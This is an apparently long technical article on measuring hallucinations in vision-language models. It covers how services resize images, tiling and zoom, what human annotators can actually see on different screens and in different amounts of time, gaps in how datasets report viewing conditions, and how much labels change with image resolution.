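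The OpenAI models' low scores on whole photos come mostly from rejections. The service rejected the photo for 215 of the 601 questions, and the researchers counted each rejection as a wrong answer. On the photos it accepted, Sol scored 79.0%. A rejected photo produces only an error message, so there is no answer to label as a hallucination. If a program catches the error and resends a smaller copy, the answer it stores is based on a lower-resolution image than anyone intended.

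When the whole photo loses a detail that tiles would recover, Claude expresses uncertainty more often than Gemini, whose wrong answers all came with high confidence. Haiku said it couldn't tell or stated low confidence in 91% of these cases and Sonnet did so in 95%, compared with 52% and 57% for the two Gemini models. Vohra and Xu calculated that sending tiles only after an unsure reply would bring Claude within 1.4 points of always using tiles.

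The form of the question probably affects this. When the printed codes were far too small to read, Gemini and the other models rarely claimed to have read one. A model has no basis for guessing a code, but a multiple-choice question always includes a plausible answer it can pick. Describing a parking lot is arguably closer to multiple choice, since "a white car" is a safe guess for most parking lots. All the models ran at a low reasoning level and answered each question once, so the percentages may differ in other settings.

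### Why a detail can arrive and go unused

A model can miss a detail even when it received it. Claude received the photo at full size for 304 of the 601 questions, and tiles still raised accuracy on those by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On the photos that the service shrank, the gains were about 17 points for both models. Qwen's results also suggest this, since its host keeps far more pixels than Claude's or Gemini's, yet it answered 71.5% of the questions correctly from the whole photo, slightly fewer than Sonnet.

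Vohra and Xu also tried to predict which photos needed tiles. They checked whether a detail 16 pixels tall would stay above the model's threshold for printed text after resizing. For Claude and Gemini, almost every photo passed, so at least 96% were marked to be sent whole, and accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than with tiles. Assuming a detail 8 pixels tall instead recovered about half of the gain from tiles for Claude.

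One problem is that a threshold set for text is too lenient for objects. In the one benchmark that marks target locations, the median target is 36 pixels across, yet tiling still raised scores by 8 to 18 points. The pixel calculation can therefore show that a detail was lost, but a result well above the threshold doesn't show that the model could use the detail it received.

*Understanding Visual Detail Hallucinations of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar weakness in 11 older models, using everyday photos. It counts an object as small if the box around it covers less than 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32-by-32 square. When asked whether an object was present, GPT-4o was right 75.1% of the time for small objects and 89.2% for a mix of ordinary ones. On questions about colour, it scored 63.0% and 85.0% respectively. All 11 models did worse on small objects, and a good score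 on ordinary objects didn't predict a good score on small ones.

Many of these errors were denials that an object was present. Qwen-VL-MAX answered "yes" for only 36.5% of the small objects that were present, though about 95% of its "yes" answers were right. A benchmark that calls every wrong answer a hallucination counts these misses together with invented objects. When the researchers enlarged the images for Qwen2-VL, it became better at detecting small objects and judging their positions, but its accuracy on colour showed no clear trend. Recognising colour may depend less on size, as would be expected if some pixels fall entirely within the object, but there were only 100 colour questions.

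Crowding is another reason models miss details. On Shi and colleagues' test images, Qwen3-VL always found both targets when there were two, but only 22% of them when there were 96, even though the image size and the number of tokens per target stayed the same. In another of their tests, GPT-5.6 found 77% of the symbols when it received pieces of an architectural drawing separately, but 47% when it received eight pieces in one request, although such a request typically contained only four symbols. Recent models do better. With 96 targets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 57% and Sonnet 5.5 found all of them. A model asked to list every car in a full parking lot may still omit some that it would have found if asked about one row.

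More pixels can make answers worse. When Shi and colleagues sent 14 large drawings through GPT-5.6's high-resolution mode, the model's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell from 0.89 to 0.33, even though each symbol covered more tokens.

### What a zoom adds

If a model answers correctly after zooming in, did it lack the pixels before? Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, point out that zooming changes several things at once. It removes the surroundings and spreads the object over more visual tokens, and if the first copy was shrunken, it also supplies new detail. To separate these effects, they collected 2,753 questions that three open models got wrong from the whole image but right after receiving a crop of the correct region from the original. They then tried cheaper kinds of help on the same questions:

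- giving the model its existing tokens for the region again;
- hiding the background, or showing the region alone without enlarging it;
- enlarging the region from the shrunken copy, which adds tokens but no information.

If none of these worked, they counted the question as needing new pixels. They repeated every operation on a random region of the same size, and credited an operation only if it worked on the right region and failed on the random one.

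In the harshest condition, the first copy had one-seventeenth of the original's pixels, or about a quarter as many along each side. Even so, enlarging the shrunken copy fixed 47 to 73% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing the failures required new pixels in 23% of cases on one set of object questions, 41% on another and 50% on questions about text. When the first copy had a quarter of the original's pixels, those shares fell to between 12 and 23%. In one example, the purple of an object was already visible in the small copy, but the model reported it only after the researchers enlarged the same pixels.

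Claude's copy of the aerial photo has one-thirteenth as many pixels as the original file, which is close to the harshest condition. A wrong answer about the car could therefore come from missing pixels or from poor use of the 5.5 pixels that arrived. Enlarging the car from a 2212 by 1659 copy and asking again can help distinguish the two. If the model now answers correctly, the evidence was in the model input. If it still fails, the next test is a crop from the original file. A single success could be luck, so repeating the test on an empty parking space is a useful check.

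The best amount of enlargement depends on the detail. Answers about objects kept improving until the objects were enlarged to 6 to 12 times their starting size per side. Answers about text stopped improving at about 4 times and got worse beyond that. These figures come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Ge and colleagues told the models where to look. When the models had to choose a region themselves from the smallest copies, they included the target for only 19 to 62% of the questions.

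### When the model does the zooming

Many current models can crop and enlarge an image while working out an answer. OpenAI introduced this in its models with o3 and o4-mini, according to its *Thinking with images* (2025). *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes Google's version, in which the model plans what to inspect and writes Python code to crop a region. The system then adds the crop to the model's context, and the model can look again or answer.

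For such a model, the model input is the first copy plus every crop it received before answering. Two answers to the same question about the same photo can therefore rest on different evidence. In one run, Claude might answer from the whole photo, where the car has 5.5 pixels. In another, it might first request an 800-pixel crop, where the car has all 20. OpenAI lists this variability as a limitation of its models, which may take different visual steps on repeated attempts. Running the question again therefore doesn't show what the model looked at the first time.

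Only a crop from the original file can restore the car's lost pixels. In Shi and colleagues' tests of models that zoom, taking crops from the original file improved Claude's F1 score by 0.09.

Some zooming does not appear in the conversation. In *Q-Zoom*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave an open model a small network that decides whether the first copy of the image is detailed enough for the question. If not, a second network picks a region, and the system cuts it from the original image. Both decisions happen inside the model, so a transcript of its reasoning would not show them, and whoever runs the model has to record the crops separately.

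Even a recorded crop doesn't prove that the model used it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites several studies that attribute most of the improvement from zoom training to better general ability and less of it to the returned crops. Two recent papers show how to check individual crops. For *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), annotators looked at the photo, the crop and the model's reasoning, then judged whether the crop had helped. *SIEVES* (2026) has stricter instructions, under which the judge sees only the crop and decides whether it contains everything the answer relies on and whether the answer agrees with it.

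The stricter test suits a claim about the colour of one car, but it would reject a correct claim about the parking lot's layout if the model got the layout from the overview.

### What to record for each answer

Nobody can reconstruct the model input later from the photo and the answer alone. A useful record contains:

- the original file's width, height, format and size in bytes;
- the image actually sent, preferably saved as a file, with any resizing or compression applied beforehand;
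- the exact model version, the date, and the detail or resolution setting;
- the number of image tokens the service reported, and any rejection or second attempt;
- whether the model could use zoom or code tools;
- each crop's position, whether it came from the original or a shrunken copy, and its size when sent.

The simplest way to know what Claude receives is to shrink the image with Anthropic's published code before sending it, and keep the smaller copy. Another way is to set the option "oversized_image" to "error", which makes the service reject an image that it would otherwise shrink silently. The reported token count is a good check for Claude and OpenAI's models, because Vohra and Xu could predict it from the resizing rules for every test image the services accepted. The count doesn't help with Gemini, which uses the same number of tokens for a small photo and a huge one of the same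 shape.

For the white car, the record might list an 8000 by 6000 file sent unchanged to Claude Opus 5.5 and one 800 by 600 crop taken from the original. An annotator can work out from this that the car had 5.5 pixels in the first view and 20 in the crop. If the record left out the crop, they would assume that the model had answered from the view with only 5.5 pixels.

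## Working out what the annotator could see

An annotator, like the model, works from a copy of the photo. The annotation page shrinks the image to fit a panel, and the browser and screen display the result. The annotator then views it from some distance, for some time, in a bright or dim room. Most of these steps are as easy to calculate as a service's resizing rule, if someone has recorded the numbers.

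### From the file to the screen

In the default view, the car takes up 3 pixels in a panel 1,200 pixels wide. If the photo appears beside the model's answer, the panel may be only 700 pixels wide, and the car takes up fewer than 2.

These widths are in CSS pixels, the browser's own units, which don't always match the pixels on the screen. On a laptop set to 150% scaling, each CSS pixel covers 1.5 screen pixels per side, so the same panel is 1,800 screen pixels wide and the car is 4.5. The car has 4.5 pixels of detail if the page loads the original file, but only 3 if the browser is stretching a 1,200-pixel preview made by the server. The browser's zoom command enlarges a panel of fixed width, but not one that adapts to the window.

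### From the screen to the eye

How large the car looks depends on its visual angle, the angle it covers at the annotator's eye. For an object $n$ screen pixels across, on a screen whose pixels are $p$ wide, at a distance $d$, the angle is

$$\theta = 2\arctan\frac{np}{2d} \approx 3438\,\frac{np}{d}\ \text{arcminutes},$$

with $p$ and $d$ in the same unit. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree.

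A 24-inch monitor with 1920 by 1080 pixels has pixels 0.277 mm wide. In the default view, the car is 0.83 mm wide on the screen and covers 4.8 arcminutes when seen from 60 cm away. At full zoom, with one screen pixel for every pixel in the file, it is 5.5 mm wide and covers 32 arcminutes from the same distance.

Suppose the annotator instead uses a phone with a screen 65 mm and 1,170 pixels wide, and holds it upright 30 cm away. With the photo fitted to the screen's width, the car spans 2.9 pixels, nearly as many as on the monitor. But these pixels are only 0.056 mm wide, so the car covers just 1.9 arcminutes. At full zoom, it covers 13 arcminutes.

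Either the screen or the eye can limit the detail an annotator sees, and counting line pairs shows which. A car $n$ pixels wide can show at most $n/2$ line pairs. If the eye can resolve $F=30$ line pairs per degree, which is within the range Loftus and Harley found, that is half a line pair per arcminute, or $\theta/2$ line pairs across a car $\theta$ arcminutes wide. The annotator can see at most the smaller of $n/2$ and $\theta/2$ line pairs.

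| View | Pixels across the car | Visual angle | Line pairs the pixels hold | Line pairs the eye resolves | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, default | 3 | 4.8′ | 1.5 | 2.4 | the screen image |
| Monitor, full zoom | 20 | 32′ | 10 | 16 | the file |
| Phone, default | 2.9 | 1.9′ | 1.5 | 0.9 | the eye |
| Phone, full zoom | 20 | 13′ | 10 | 6.4 | the eye |

On the monitor, the annotator can see all the detail in the pixels, so only zooming helps. On the phone, bringing the screen closer or enlarging the photo past full zoom helps. By the Johnson formula, about 85% of viewers would recognise the car at full zoom on the phone, compared with 98% on the monitor. In the default view, fewer than half would notice anything on the phone, compared with 82% on the monitor. These percentages are only a rough guide because they combine an eye limit from experiments with faces and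 thresholds from experiments with vehicles.

With $F=30$, the eye rather than the pixels limits the visible detail when one pixel covers less than an arcminute, which happens beyond 95 cm on this monitor and beyond 19 cm on the phone. Few people sit 95 cm from a desk monitor. *Controlling for Participants’ Viewing Distance in Large-Scale, Psychophysical Online Experiments* (Li, Joo and colleagues, 2020) estimated how far 793 volunteers sat from their own screens and found distances from 17 to 68 cm, with an average of 47 cm. Over that range, the car in the monitor's default view would shrink from 16 arcminutes to 4, and the pixels would still be the limit.

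That holds for normal eyesight. Someone who needs letters twice the normal size has an $F$ of about 15, and their eyesight becomes the limit at 48 cm. They would see more detail by leaning in or wearing their glasses. To guard against this problem, Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2015), in *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality*, asked online participants whether they normally wore glasses or contact lenses and whether they had them on. They discarded the ratings of people who normally wore them but didn't have them on.

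Room light reflecting off the screen adds equally to dark and light areas, which lowers contrast, especially on a dim screen. Contrast here is the difference between two brightnesses divided by their sum. Suppose the screen's white is 250 candelas per square metre, a common desktop level. A white car with a pixel value of 230 on asphalt with a value of 80 then has a contrast of about 0.82. Reflections of 50 candelas per square metre reduce it to 0.56, and also dimming the screen's white to 50 reduces it to 0.25. The annotator could probably still see the white car easily but might not be able to tell a dark grey one from the asphalt.

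### How long people need to look

Even a detail that the screen shows well can take time to recognise. Benoni and colleagues measured this with their ten minimal images, which people can only just recognise. They assigned each of 332 students to one viewing time. A chinrest kept the students 57.5 cm from a 22-inch monitor. Each image covered 3 degrees, so a single sample of a typical image covered about 12 arcminutes, and the limits of normal eyesight can't have made the images hard to recognise.

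In half of the timed conditions, a scrambled version of the image appeared for 50 milliseconds immediately after the original. A mask like this interrupts the processing that otherwise continues after an image disappears. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer.

| Viewing time | Recognised, with mask | Recognised, without mask |
|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | 18% | 45% |
| 500 milliseconds | 45% | 48% |
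| 1 second | 50% | 59% |
| 2 seconds | 60% | 59% |
| Unlimited | n/a | 69% |

Short viewing mostly hurts the recognition of borderline details. People recognised 99% of whole objects after 200 milliseconds with a mask. Under the same conditions, they recognised only 34% of slightly larger or finer versions of the minimal images, but 93% with unlimited time. The effect of viewing time also varied among the minimal images. Recognition of part of a pair of glasses rose from 13% to 91% between the shortest masked view and unlimited time, while recognition of a suit rose only from 34% to 46%. After 200 milliseconds without a mask, 94% of people recognised part of a car, which is no worse than with unlimited time.

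The rise from 18% to 69% exaggerates how much hurrying is likely to affect annotators. They aren't shown a scrambled picture after each aerial photo, and they rarely look for only a fifth of a second. Comparing two seconds with unlimited time is closer to their situation, and there recognition rose only from about 60% to 69%. Those figures come from ten greyscale images and separate groups of people.

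The annotator's task is also harder than the students' in one way and easier in another. An annotator has to find the car first, while the students always knew where to look, but the annotator has already read "there is a white car", and the students had to name an object with no hint. So the experiment gives a reason to allow more than two seconds for a borderline detail after the annotator has found it, but it can't show how many seconds a whole claim needs.

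### Searching takes longer than looking

Ionescu, Alexe and colleagues (2017), in *How hard can it be?*, timed people as they searched 11,540 everyday photos. Each annotator read a question such as "Is there a dog in the next image?", clicked to see the photo, and clicked again once they had decided, which made the photo disappear. Each photo had two questions, one with the correct answer "yes" and one with "no", and three people answered each question. The researchers turned the response times into a difficulty score for each photo, with a penalty for wrong answers.

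Photos with smaller objects tended to be harder. The rank correlation between difficulty and the average area of the objects was −0.28, which means that in roughly 64% of pairs the photo with smaller objects had the higher difficulty score. Difficulty also rose with the number of objects (0.32) and their distance from the centre (0.29). These factors overlap, since a photo with many objects usually has small ones, so size alone may account for less than the correlation suggests. However, the correlation could also understate the effect of size, because the researchers discarded every response longer than 20 seconds, and a person looking for a tiny object could easily need more time than that.

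The aerial photo is much harder. At full zoom, a panel of 1,200 by 900 pixels shows about one forty-fourth of it, and an annotator who moves the panel in a regular grid needs 49 views to cover the whole photo. At two seconds per view, that takes 98 seconds.

An annotator can confirm "there is a white car" after a single sighting, but has to search the entire photo to reject it. Someone who reaches a time limit has usually not found the car, and will be tempted to mark the claim as a hallucination even if it is correct. Opening the page at the region the claim is about removes most of this problem. For a claim with no stated location, annotators need either enough time to search the whole photo or the option to answer that they didn't finish.

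Paying per item also puts pressure on annotators to work quickly. Ghadiyaram and Bovik paid 30 cents for rating 50 images, and the median participant took 4.37 minutes, which is 5.2 seconds per image and about $4.12 an hour. Five seconds may be enough to judge overall picture quality, but it would leave half a second per claim for a description with ten claims. An annotator who spent ten more seconds zooming into each image would earn only $1.42 an hour. Mickus and colleagues avoided much of this pressure by paying about €15 an hour. Their annotators each handled roughly 1,250 items over a month, at their own pace, and could go back and change earlier answers.

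### Evidence that device and distance matter little

Some evidence suggests that viewing conditions matter little. Ghadiyaram and Bovik collected over 350,000 ratings of 1,162 photos from more than 8,100 people, who used whatever screens they had. Participants rated photos on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", which the researchers converted to a score of up to 100. Average scores hardly differed between people who used different types of device or sat at different distances. The online averages also ranked a few control images in almost the same order as another team's laboratory tests had (a correlation of 0.985).

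The comparison of devices and distances used only five photos, so it is much smaller than the study as a whole. Participants reported their own viewing distance as under 15 inches, 15 to 30 inches, or more than 30 inches, and too few chose the last option to include it. They also reported what type of device they used, but not its resolution. Ghadiyaram and Bovik don't rule out an effect of distance and suggest that it may depend on screen resolution.

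The visual-angle calculation gives another reason to expect no difference. The distance comparison included only desktop users. On an ordinary desktop monitor, the pixels limit what people can see at any distance up to about 95 cm, and 30 inches is 76 cm. Moving from 35 cm to 70 cm would therefore hide few details, even if the task had been to find cars.

Quality ratings also depend less on fine detail than hallucination labels do. Blur, grain and poor exposure affect large parts of a photo, and a viewer can judge them from a reduced copy. If a smaller screen hides the finest grain, the score may move by a few points. But if a claim is about one car near the threshold size, a small loss of detail can change the answer from "yes" to "no".

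Averaging also hides differences between viewers. About 175 people rated each photo, and the standard deviation of their scores was typically 19 points. The average of 175 ratings has a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 11 points for the average of three. Mickus and colleagues used three annotators per item, and many projects use only one.

Benoni and colleagues provide contrary evidence from a task closer to recognising details. People in the laboratory recognised 69% of the minimal images, while online workers with unlimited time had earlier recognised 80% of the same images. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that uncontrolled screens made people worse at the task. The researchers suggest that the fixed display size in the laboratory may not have been ideal, and that people at home could adjust their view.

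However, minimal images are so small that any screen can show all their pixels, whereas the default view of the aerial photo discards about 98% of the pixels in the file. These studies suggest that a project can usually let annotators choose their own desktop monitor and chair, but they provide no evidence that phones, or pages that shrink the photo, are adequate.

### What hallucination datasets report

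Vision researchers routinely publish the numbers needed for the calculations above. *The functional role of spatial anisotropies in ensemble perception*, for example, gives the monitor model, its size and resolution (24 inches, 1920 by 1080), the lighting and the viewing distance (57 cm). Papers that introduce hallucination datasets tend to describe the labels and quality checks thoroughly but give almost no detail about the viewing conditions.

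For comparison, the supplement to *ZINA*, a system for finding and correcting hallucinations, describes the VisionHall dataset, for which 211 crowd workers clicked on incorrect words in image descriptions. *Hal-Eval* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to insert errors into existing captions, so most of its labels don't depend on what an annotator could see on a screen.

| Dataset | How people judged the images | Image size, zoom and device | Viewing time |
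|---|---|---|---|
| SHEEP, by Mickus and colleagues | Three annotators marked errors in each answer | Not stated in the guidelines | Self-paced over a month |
| RePOPE, by Neuhaus and Hein | Two people agreed whether an object was "visible in the image" | Not stated | Not stated |
| HalDec-Bench, by Saito and colleagues | Crowd workers judged sentences, then reviewers checked them | Not stated, apart from a screenshot of the page | Not stated |
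| VisionHall, from *ZINA* | Crowd workers selected wrong words | Not stated in the instructions | Not stated |

Some of the missing details may be in a separate user guide that Mickus and colleagues gave annotators for their annotation platform, but the paper doesn't reproduce it. In the published guidelines, they ask annotators to examine the image carefully but don't explain whether that includes zooming.

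To control quality in HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues ran a trial on 100 images, dropped annotators whose work wasn't good enough, and checked the remaining annotators' work after about every 200 images. In a final check of 539 sentences, they judged 97% of the labels correct. But without the display size, nobody can tell whether an object labelled "unknown" was too small in the image file or only as displayed on the page. Saito and colleagues modelled their three-way labelling scheme on M-HalDetect, a dataset by Gunjal and colleagues in which the answer "Unsure" is similarly ambiguous.

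Jiang and colleagues checked their automatic evaluator by having fifteen people look for hallucinations in three models' descriptions of 50 images. In describing this comparison, the researchers specify the reference captions and object lists that came with the images, but not the images' size on screen.

These gaps matter less for some datasets. RePOPE uses photos from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that are mostly about 640 pixels on the longer side, and a desktop page can show them at full size. If someone reuses a page built for these photos to show satellite images, scanned plans or 48-megapixel phone photos, the same panel leaves out most of the pixels in the file.

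### A minimum viewing specification

A team can settle most of the uncertainty before the first annotator starts. At a minimum, it should fix:

- **The source of the image.** When an annotator zooms, the page should load pixels from the original file and not stretch a preview.
- **The panel.** Its width in screen pixels should be the same for everyone, with a smallest permitted screen. For large photos, it is simplest to exclude phones.
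- **The zoom range.** Annotators need at least one screen pixel per file pixel, and about twice that enlargement on phones and other screens with very small pixels.
- **The search.** The instructions should state which region an annotator must inspect, and at what zoom, before marking a claim as a hallucination.
- **Time and pay.** Pay should cover searching and zooming. If a time limit is necessary, a trial run on the smallest details can show how long people need.

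The page can record the rest automatically. For each session, it should store the size of the panel and the number of screen pixels per browser unit. For each claim, it should store the number of seconds from the claim's appearance to the answer, along with the time, scale and region in view for every zoom or pan. Ionescu and colleagues started their clock only after the annotator had read the question and asked for the image, so their measurement excludes reading time. Long pauses need care, because an annotator who does nothing for 40 seconds could be studying the image or taking a break.

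With these records, the team can tell how much detail was on screen when an annotator chose a label. If the annotator answered without zooming, the car was displayed at 3 pixels. If the log shows the right region at full zoom for six seconds, the car was displayed at 20, although the team can't be sure from the log that the annotator was looking at that part of the panel.

A browser doesn't provide the width of its pixels in millimetres or the annotator's distance from the screen. Li and colleagues developed a method called the virtual chinrest that measures both without special equipment. Participants first hold a bank card against the screen and adjust a picture of a card until it is the same size. Bank cards are 85.60 mm wide, so dividing the picture's width in browser units by 85.60 gives the number of units per millimetre.

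The second task uses the blind spot, the place where the optic nerve leaves the eye and the retina can't detect light. Participants close the right eye and look at a black square while a red dot moves away from it to the left. They press a key when the dot disappears. If the dot is then a distance $s$ from the square, the viewing distance is

$$d = \frac{s}{\tan 13.5^\circ}.$$

On the 24-inch monitor without scaling, the matching card is 309 pixels wide, which gives 3.61 pixels per millimetre. If the dot disappears 520 pixels from the square, $s$ is 144 mm and $d$ is 60 cm.

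Li and colleagues tested the method with 12 people at three distances and on two screens, and the estimates were off by 3.25 cm on average. At 60 cm, an error of that size would change the car's visual angle from 4.8 arcminutes to between 4.5 and 5.0, which is too little to matter here. People's movements add a similar amount of error. In the online experiment, a participant's distance typically varied by about 4 cm between measurements, though one person's varied by nearly 23 cm.

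The card task takes little effort and is worth including for everyone. The blind-spot task is more tedious, and on an ordinary desktop monitor, viewing distance rarely decides what an annotator can see. The task is more useful if the team allows phones or high-resolution laptops, where the eye rather than the screen may limit what the annotator can see. Neither task measures eyesight, glare or a dimmed screen. To cover these, each session can begin by asking the annotator to type a few small, faint letters that match the hardest details in size and contrast.

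## How much labels change with resolution, and how to test your own

No published experiment seems to have varied an annotator's display size, zoom or viewing time and then counted hallucination labels, and none appears on the preprint server arXiv or the medical index PubMed. Schild and de Melo varied the resolution of images for models, but asked people only whether the altered images kept the same meaning in relation to the question. The best evidence about annotators comes from a related task, in which people judge storm damage to buildings from photos with different amounts of detail.

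### The same buildings from a drone and a satellite

*Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared damage labels for 15,814 buildings in the paths of Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. Each building had one label from drone images, with pixels 2 to 5 centimetres across, and at least one from satellite images, with pixels 30 to 80 centimetres across. Annotators used the same building outlines and the same scale for both: no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed, or "un-classified" if an outline contained no obvious building.

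The drone and satellite labels disagreed for 29.02% of the buildings, the lowest of four estimates. Most buildings appeared in more than one satellite image, and for this estimate the researchers picked a satellite label that matched the drone label whenever there was one. Disagreement was 32% when they picked the satellite image closest in date to the drone image, and 36% when they picked mismatches wherever possible. The 32% figure is probably the best guide to what a team would find in practice.

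Satellite labels tended to show less damage than drone labels, by at least 20.43% on the study's own measure. For every 10 buildings with minor damage in both sets of labels, about 13 had minor damage in the drone labels but no damage in the satellite labels. For every 10 with major damage in both, about 24 had major damage in the drone labels but minor or no damage in the satellite labels. But the number of destroyed buildings was similar in both sets.

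We would expect this pattern if fine detail were the cause. A house 10 metres wide spans about 330 pixels at 3 centimetres per pixel and 33 at 30 centimetres, so whether it is still standing is clear in either image. But a half-metre patch of missing roof tiles shrinks from about 17 pixels across to fewer than 2.

However, the drone and satellite labels differed in more than resolution:

- **Dates.** The satellite images were taken between five days before and two days after the drone images, so a building could have changed in between. The researchers left out one set of images because the flooding had changed substantially.
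- **Annotators.** The drone labels came from an existing dataset, while 83 annotators made the satellite labels for this study. The authors of the drone dataset advised on how to apply the scale, and reviewers checked both sets, but one group may still have been stricter.
- **Viewing angle.** A satellite may photograph a building at a slant and through haze, which can hide damage regardless of the pixel count.

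Dates alone are unlikely to explain the result. Manzini and colleagues also compared 16,261 pairs of satellite labels for the same building, and only 7.4% disagreed. But that figure probably understates ordinary disagreement, because a committee reviewed all the satellite images of each building together and could make their labels consistent. The committee never saw the drone images, so there was no similar step to make the drone and satellite labels consistent with each other. It's therefore hard to say how much of the 29% comes from resolution.

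Manzini and colleagues warn against treating the drone labels as correct just because the images are sharper. They had no access to labels from ground inspections, and flood damage may not be visible from above in any image. They mention a case from Hurricane Laura in which people mislabelled damage in drone images, and repairable houses were demolished as a result. They also warn that a satellite model trained on drone labels would learn to report more damage than its images can support.

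### What a single review leaves uncorrected

If blurry images produce unreliable labels, one remedy is to have someone check them. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works, using 74,128 damage labels on images from drones, crewed aircraft and satellites. Most of the 187 annotators were high-school students. One reviewer checked each label, and then a committee discussed the labels and chose a final one.

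| | Drone, 3 cm per pixel | Crewed aircraft, 15 cm | Satellite, 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's label differed from the committee's | not recorded | 25.27% | 36.95% |
| Label still differed after one review | 6.85% | 14.05% | 20.86% |

About 56% of the original disagreement remained after one review, for both aircraft and satellite images. Reviewers mostly failed to change labels that the committee later changed. When they did change a satellite label, the committee accepted the new label in 77.2% of cases and restored the annotator's in 10.4%. But it revised 20.3% of the satellite labels that reviewers had left unchanged. A reviewer who sees the same blurry picture may have no reason to object to the first label, so a second person's approval is weak evidence that a claim about a small detail is right.

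The changes also went in both directions. Compared with the committee's final labels, annotators had more often reported too little damage in aircraft images (62.1% of the changes that raised or lowered damage raised it) and too much in satellite images (56.1% lowered it). So when detail is poor, annotators may report damage that isn't there as well as miss real damage.

Manzini and colleagues say that these differences can't be put down to resolution or any other single cause either, because the sources also covered different disasters and had different annotators. Only 22 people labelled more than one source. The committee also saw aircraft and satellite images of a building side by side, so it may have changed some satellite labels because of something visible only from the aircraft. The project used the committee's labels as its reference, but nobody checked them against the buildings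 themselves.

A smaller comparison, *Citizen crowds and experts*, avoids one of these problems by having the same people count leaves in plant images at both resolutions. An experienced observer counted fewer leaves at the lower resolution, while an inexperienced one was less affected. The researchers suggest that the inexperienced observer missed young leaves at both resolutions for lack of training in spotting them. The effect of a better view depends on who is looking, so a team should test it with its own annotators.

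### Which corrections in relabelled benchmarks involve visibility

Corrections to hallucination benchmarks can also suggest how often annotators miss small things, but only if we separate missed objects from disputes about names. When Neuhaus and Hein relabelled POPE, they found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers and 1.7% of the "no" answers were wrong. Most of the wrong "yes" answers came from look-alikes, such as scooters labelled as motorcycles. The wrong "no" answers include objects that were hard to see.

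POPE comes in three versions, each with the same 1,500 "yes" questions and its own 1,500 "no" questions about objects absent from the photo. One version uses absent objects chosen at random, another uses those most common in the dataset, and the third, called adversarial, uses those that usually appear alongside what is in the photo.

| Version | "No" answers that should be "yes" | "No" answers that are ambiguous |
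|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

These missed objects account for about 77 of the 4,500 "no" questions, and some were hidden behind something rather than too small to see. So a better view could have corrected at most 1.7% of the "no" answers, unless Neuhaus and Hein missed objects too. But the photos fit on a desktop screen at full size, so the figure may be much too low for large aerial photos.

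The most striking change was in false positives, where a model wrongly says that an object is present. In the random version, their number almost doubled for most models. InternVL2.5-26B went from 60 to 111, and Ovis2-4B from 24 to 49. Correcting the label for an object that the first annotators missed can't add a false positive, because it changes the right answer to "yes". The extra ones must come from the roughly 139 questions whose answer changed from "yes" to "no". On these, the models had made the same mistakes about look-alikes as the first annotators, so their answers matched the old labels and counted as correct.

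In the adversarial version, false positives fell slightly, from 361 to 317 for InternVL2.5-26B. Finding missed objects and dropping the ambiguous questions both contributed to this.

The corrections also changed the ranking of the 17 models by F1 score, averaged over the three versions. This table shows some of the largest changes.

| Model | How often it said "yes" under the old labels | Old rank | New rank |
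|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1 | 10 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 7 | 16 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 14 | 4 |

Models that answered "yes" less often tended to rise in the ranking, because the old labels had counted it as an error when they correctly denied that a scooter was a motorcycle. Small changes in score were enough to reorder the models, since only 1.3 points separated the first from the tenth under the old labels. With scores this close, a modest number of labels that depend on the annotator's screen could also change the order.

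*DASH* rechecked the photos for the 137 POPE questions where the model PaliGemma said "yes" and the official answer was "no". The object was present in 35 cases (25.5%), and another 31 (22.6%) were ambiguous, so only about half of the apparent hallucinations were clearly hallucinations. The 25.5% is far higher than the 1.7% for all official "no" answers because a model that detects an object missing from the labels will say "yes", which concentrates these labeling errors among its apparent hallucinations. *DASH* doesn't report how many of the 35 objects were small or faint, so these figures don't measure the effect of resolution.

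They did explain some of the difficult cases when they checked a different set of images, which they had collected themselves. Low resolution made it hard to identify a barn, a bookshop and a train, and they note that a house and a barn are almost impossible to tell apart from the air. Several mountain bikes were present but tiny. In other cases, the meaning of the label was in dispute. "Glasses" could mean eyewear or drinking glasses, and "soccer" referred to the ball, so a photo of a referee was hard to label. A larger screen might have helped with the barn, if the file contained more detail than the screen showed, but it would not have settled which meaning of "glasses" was intended.

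A team that rechecks its own labels should record a reason for each correction, such as "too small", "partly hidden" or "different definition", so that it can tell which errors a better view might have prevented.

### Comparing two views of the same claims

A team can use a few hundred claims to measure how much its labels depend on the view. Annotators judge each claim in two views, and the team compares the two labels for each claim.

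The sample should contain about the same number of claims at each size, measured as pixels on target in the default view. It should also include objects large enough that the view shouldn't matter. False claims have no object to measure, so the team has to estimate how large the object would be. If a model invents a car in the aerial photo, the team should record 3 pixels, because a real car there would be about that size.

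Observers disagree more about small objects even when the view stays the same. For *Mitosis Counting in Breast Cancer*, three observers marked dividing cells in microscope images. The cells that only one observer marked were 8.7 micrometres long on average, compared with 9.8 for those that all three marked.

The two views should differ in only one respect. To test the effect of zoom, one could show the whole photo in the default view and the other the relevant region at full zoom. A box should mark the region in both, because otherwise the zoomed view would also save annotators from having to search for it. The time limit and instructions should also be the same.

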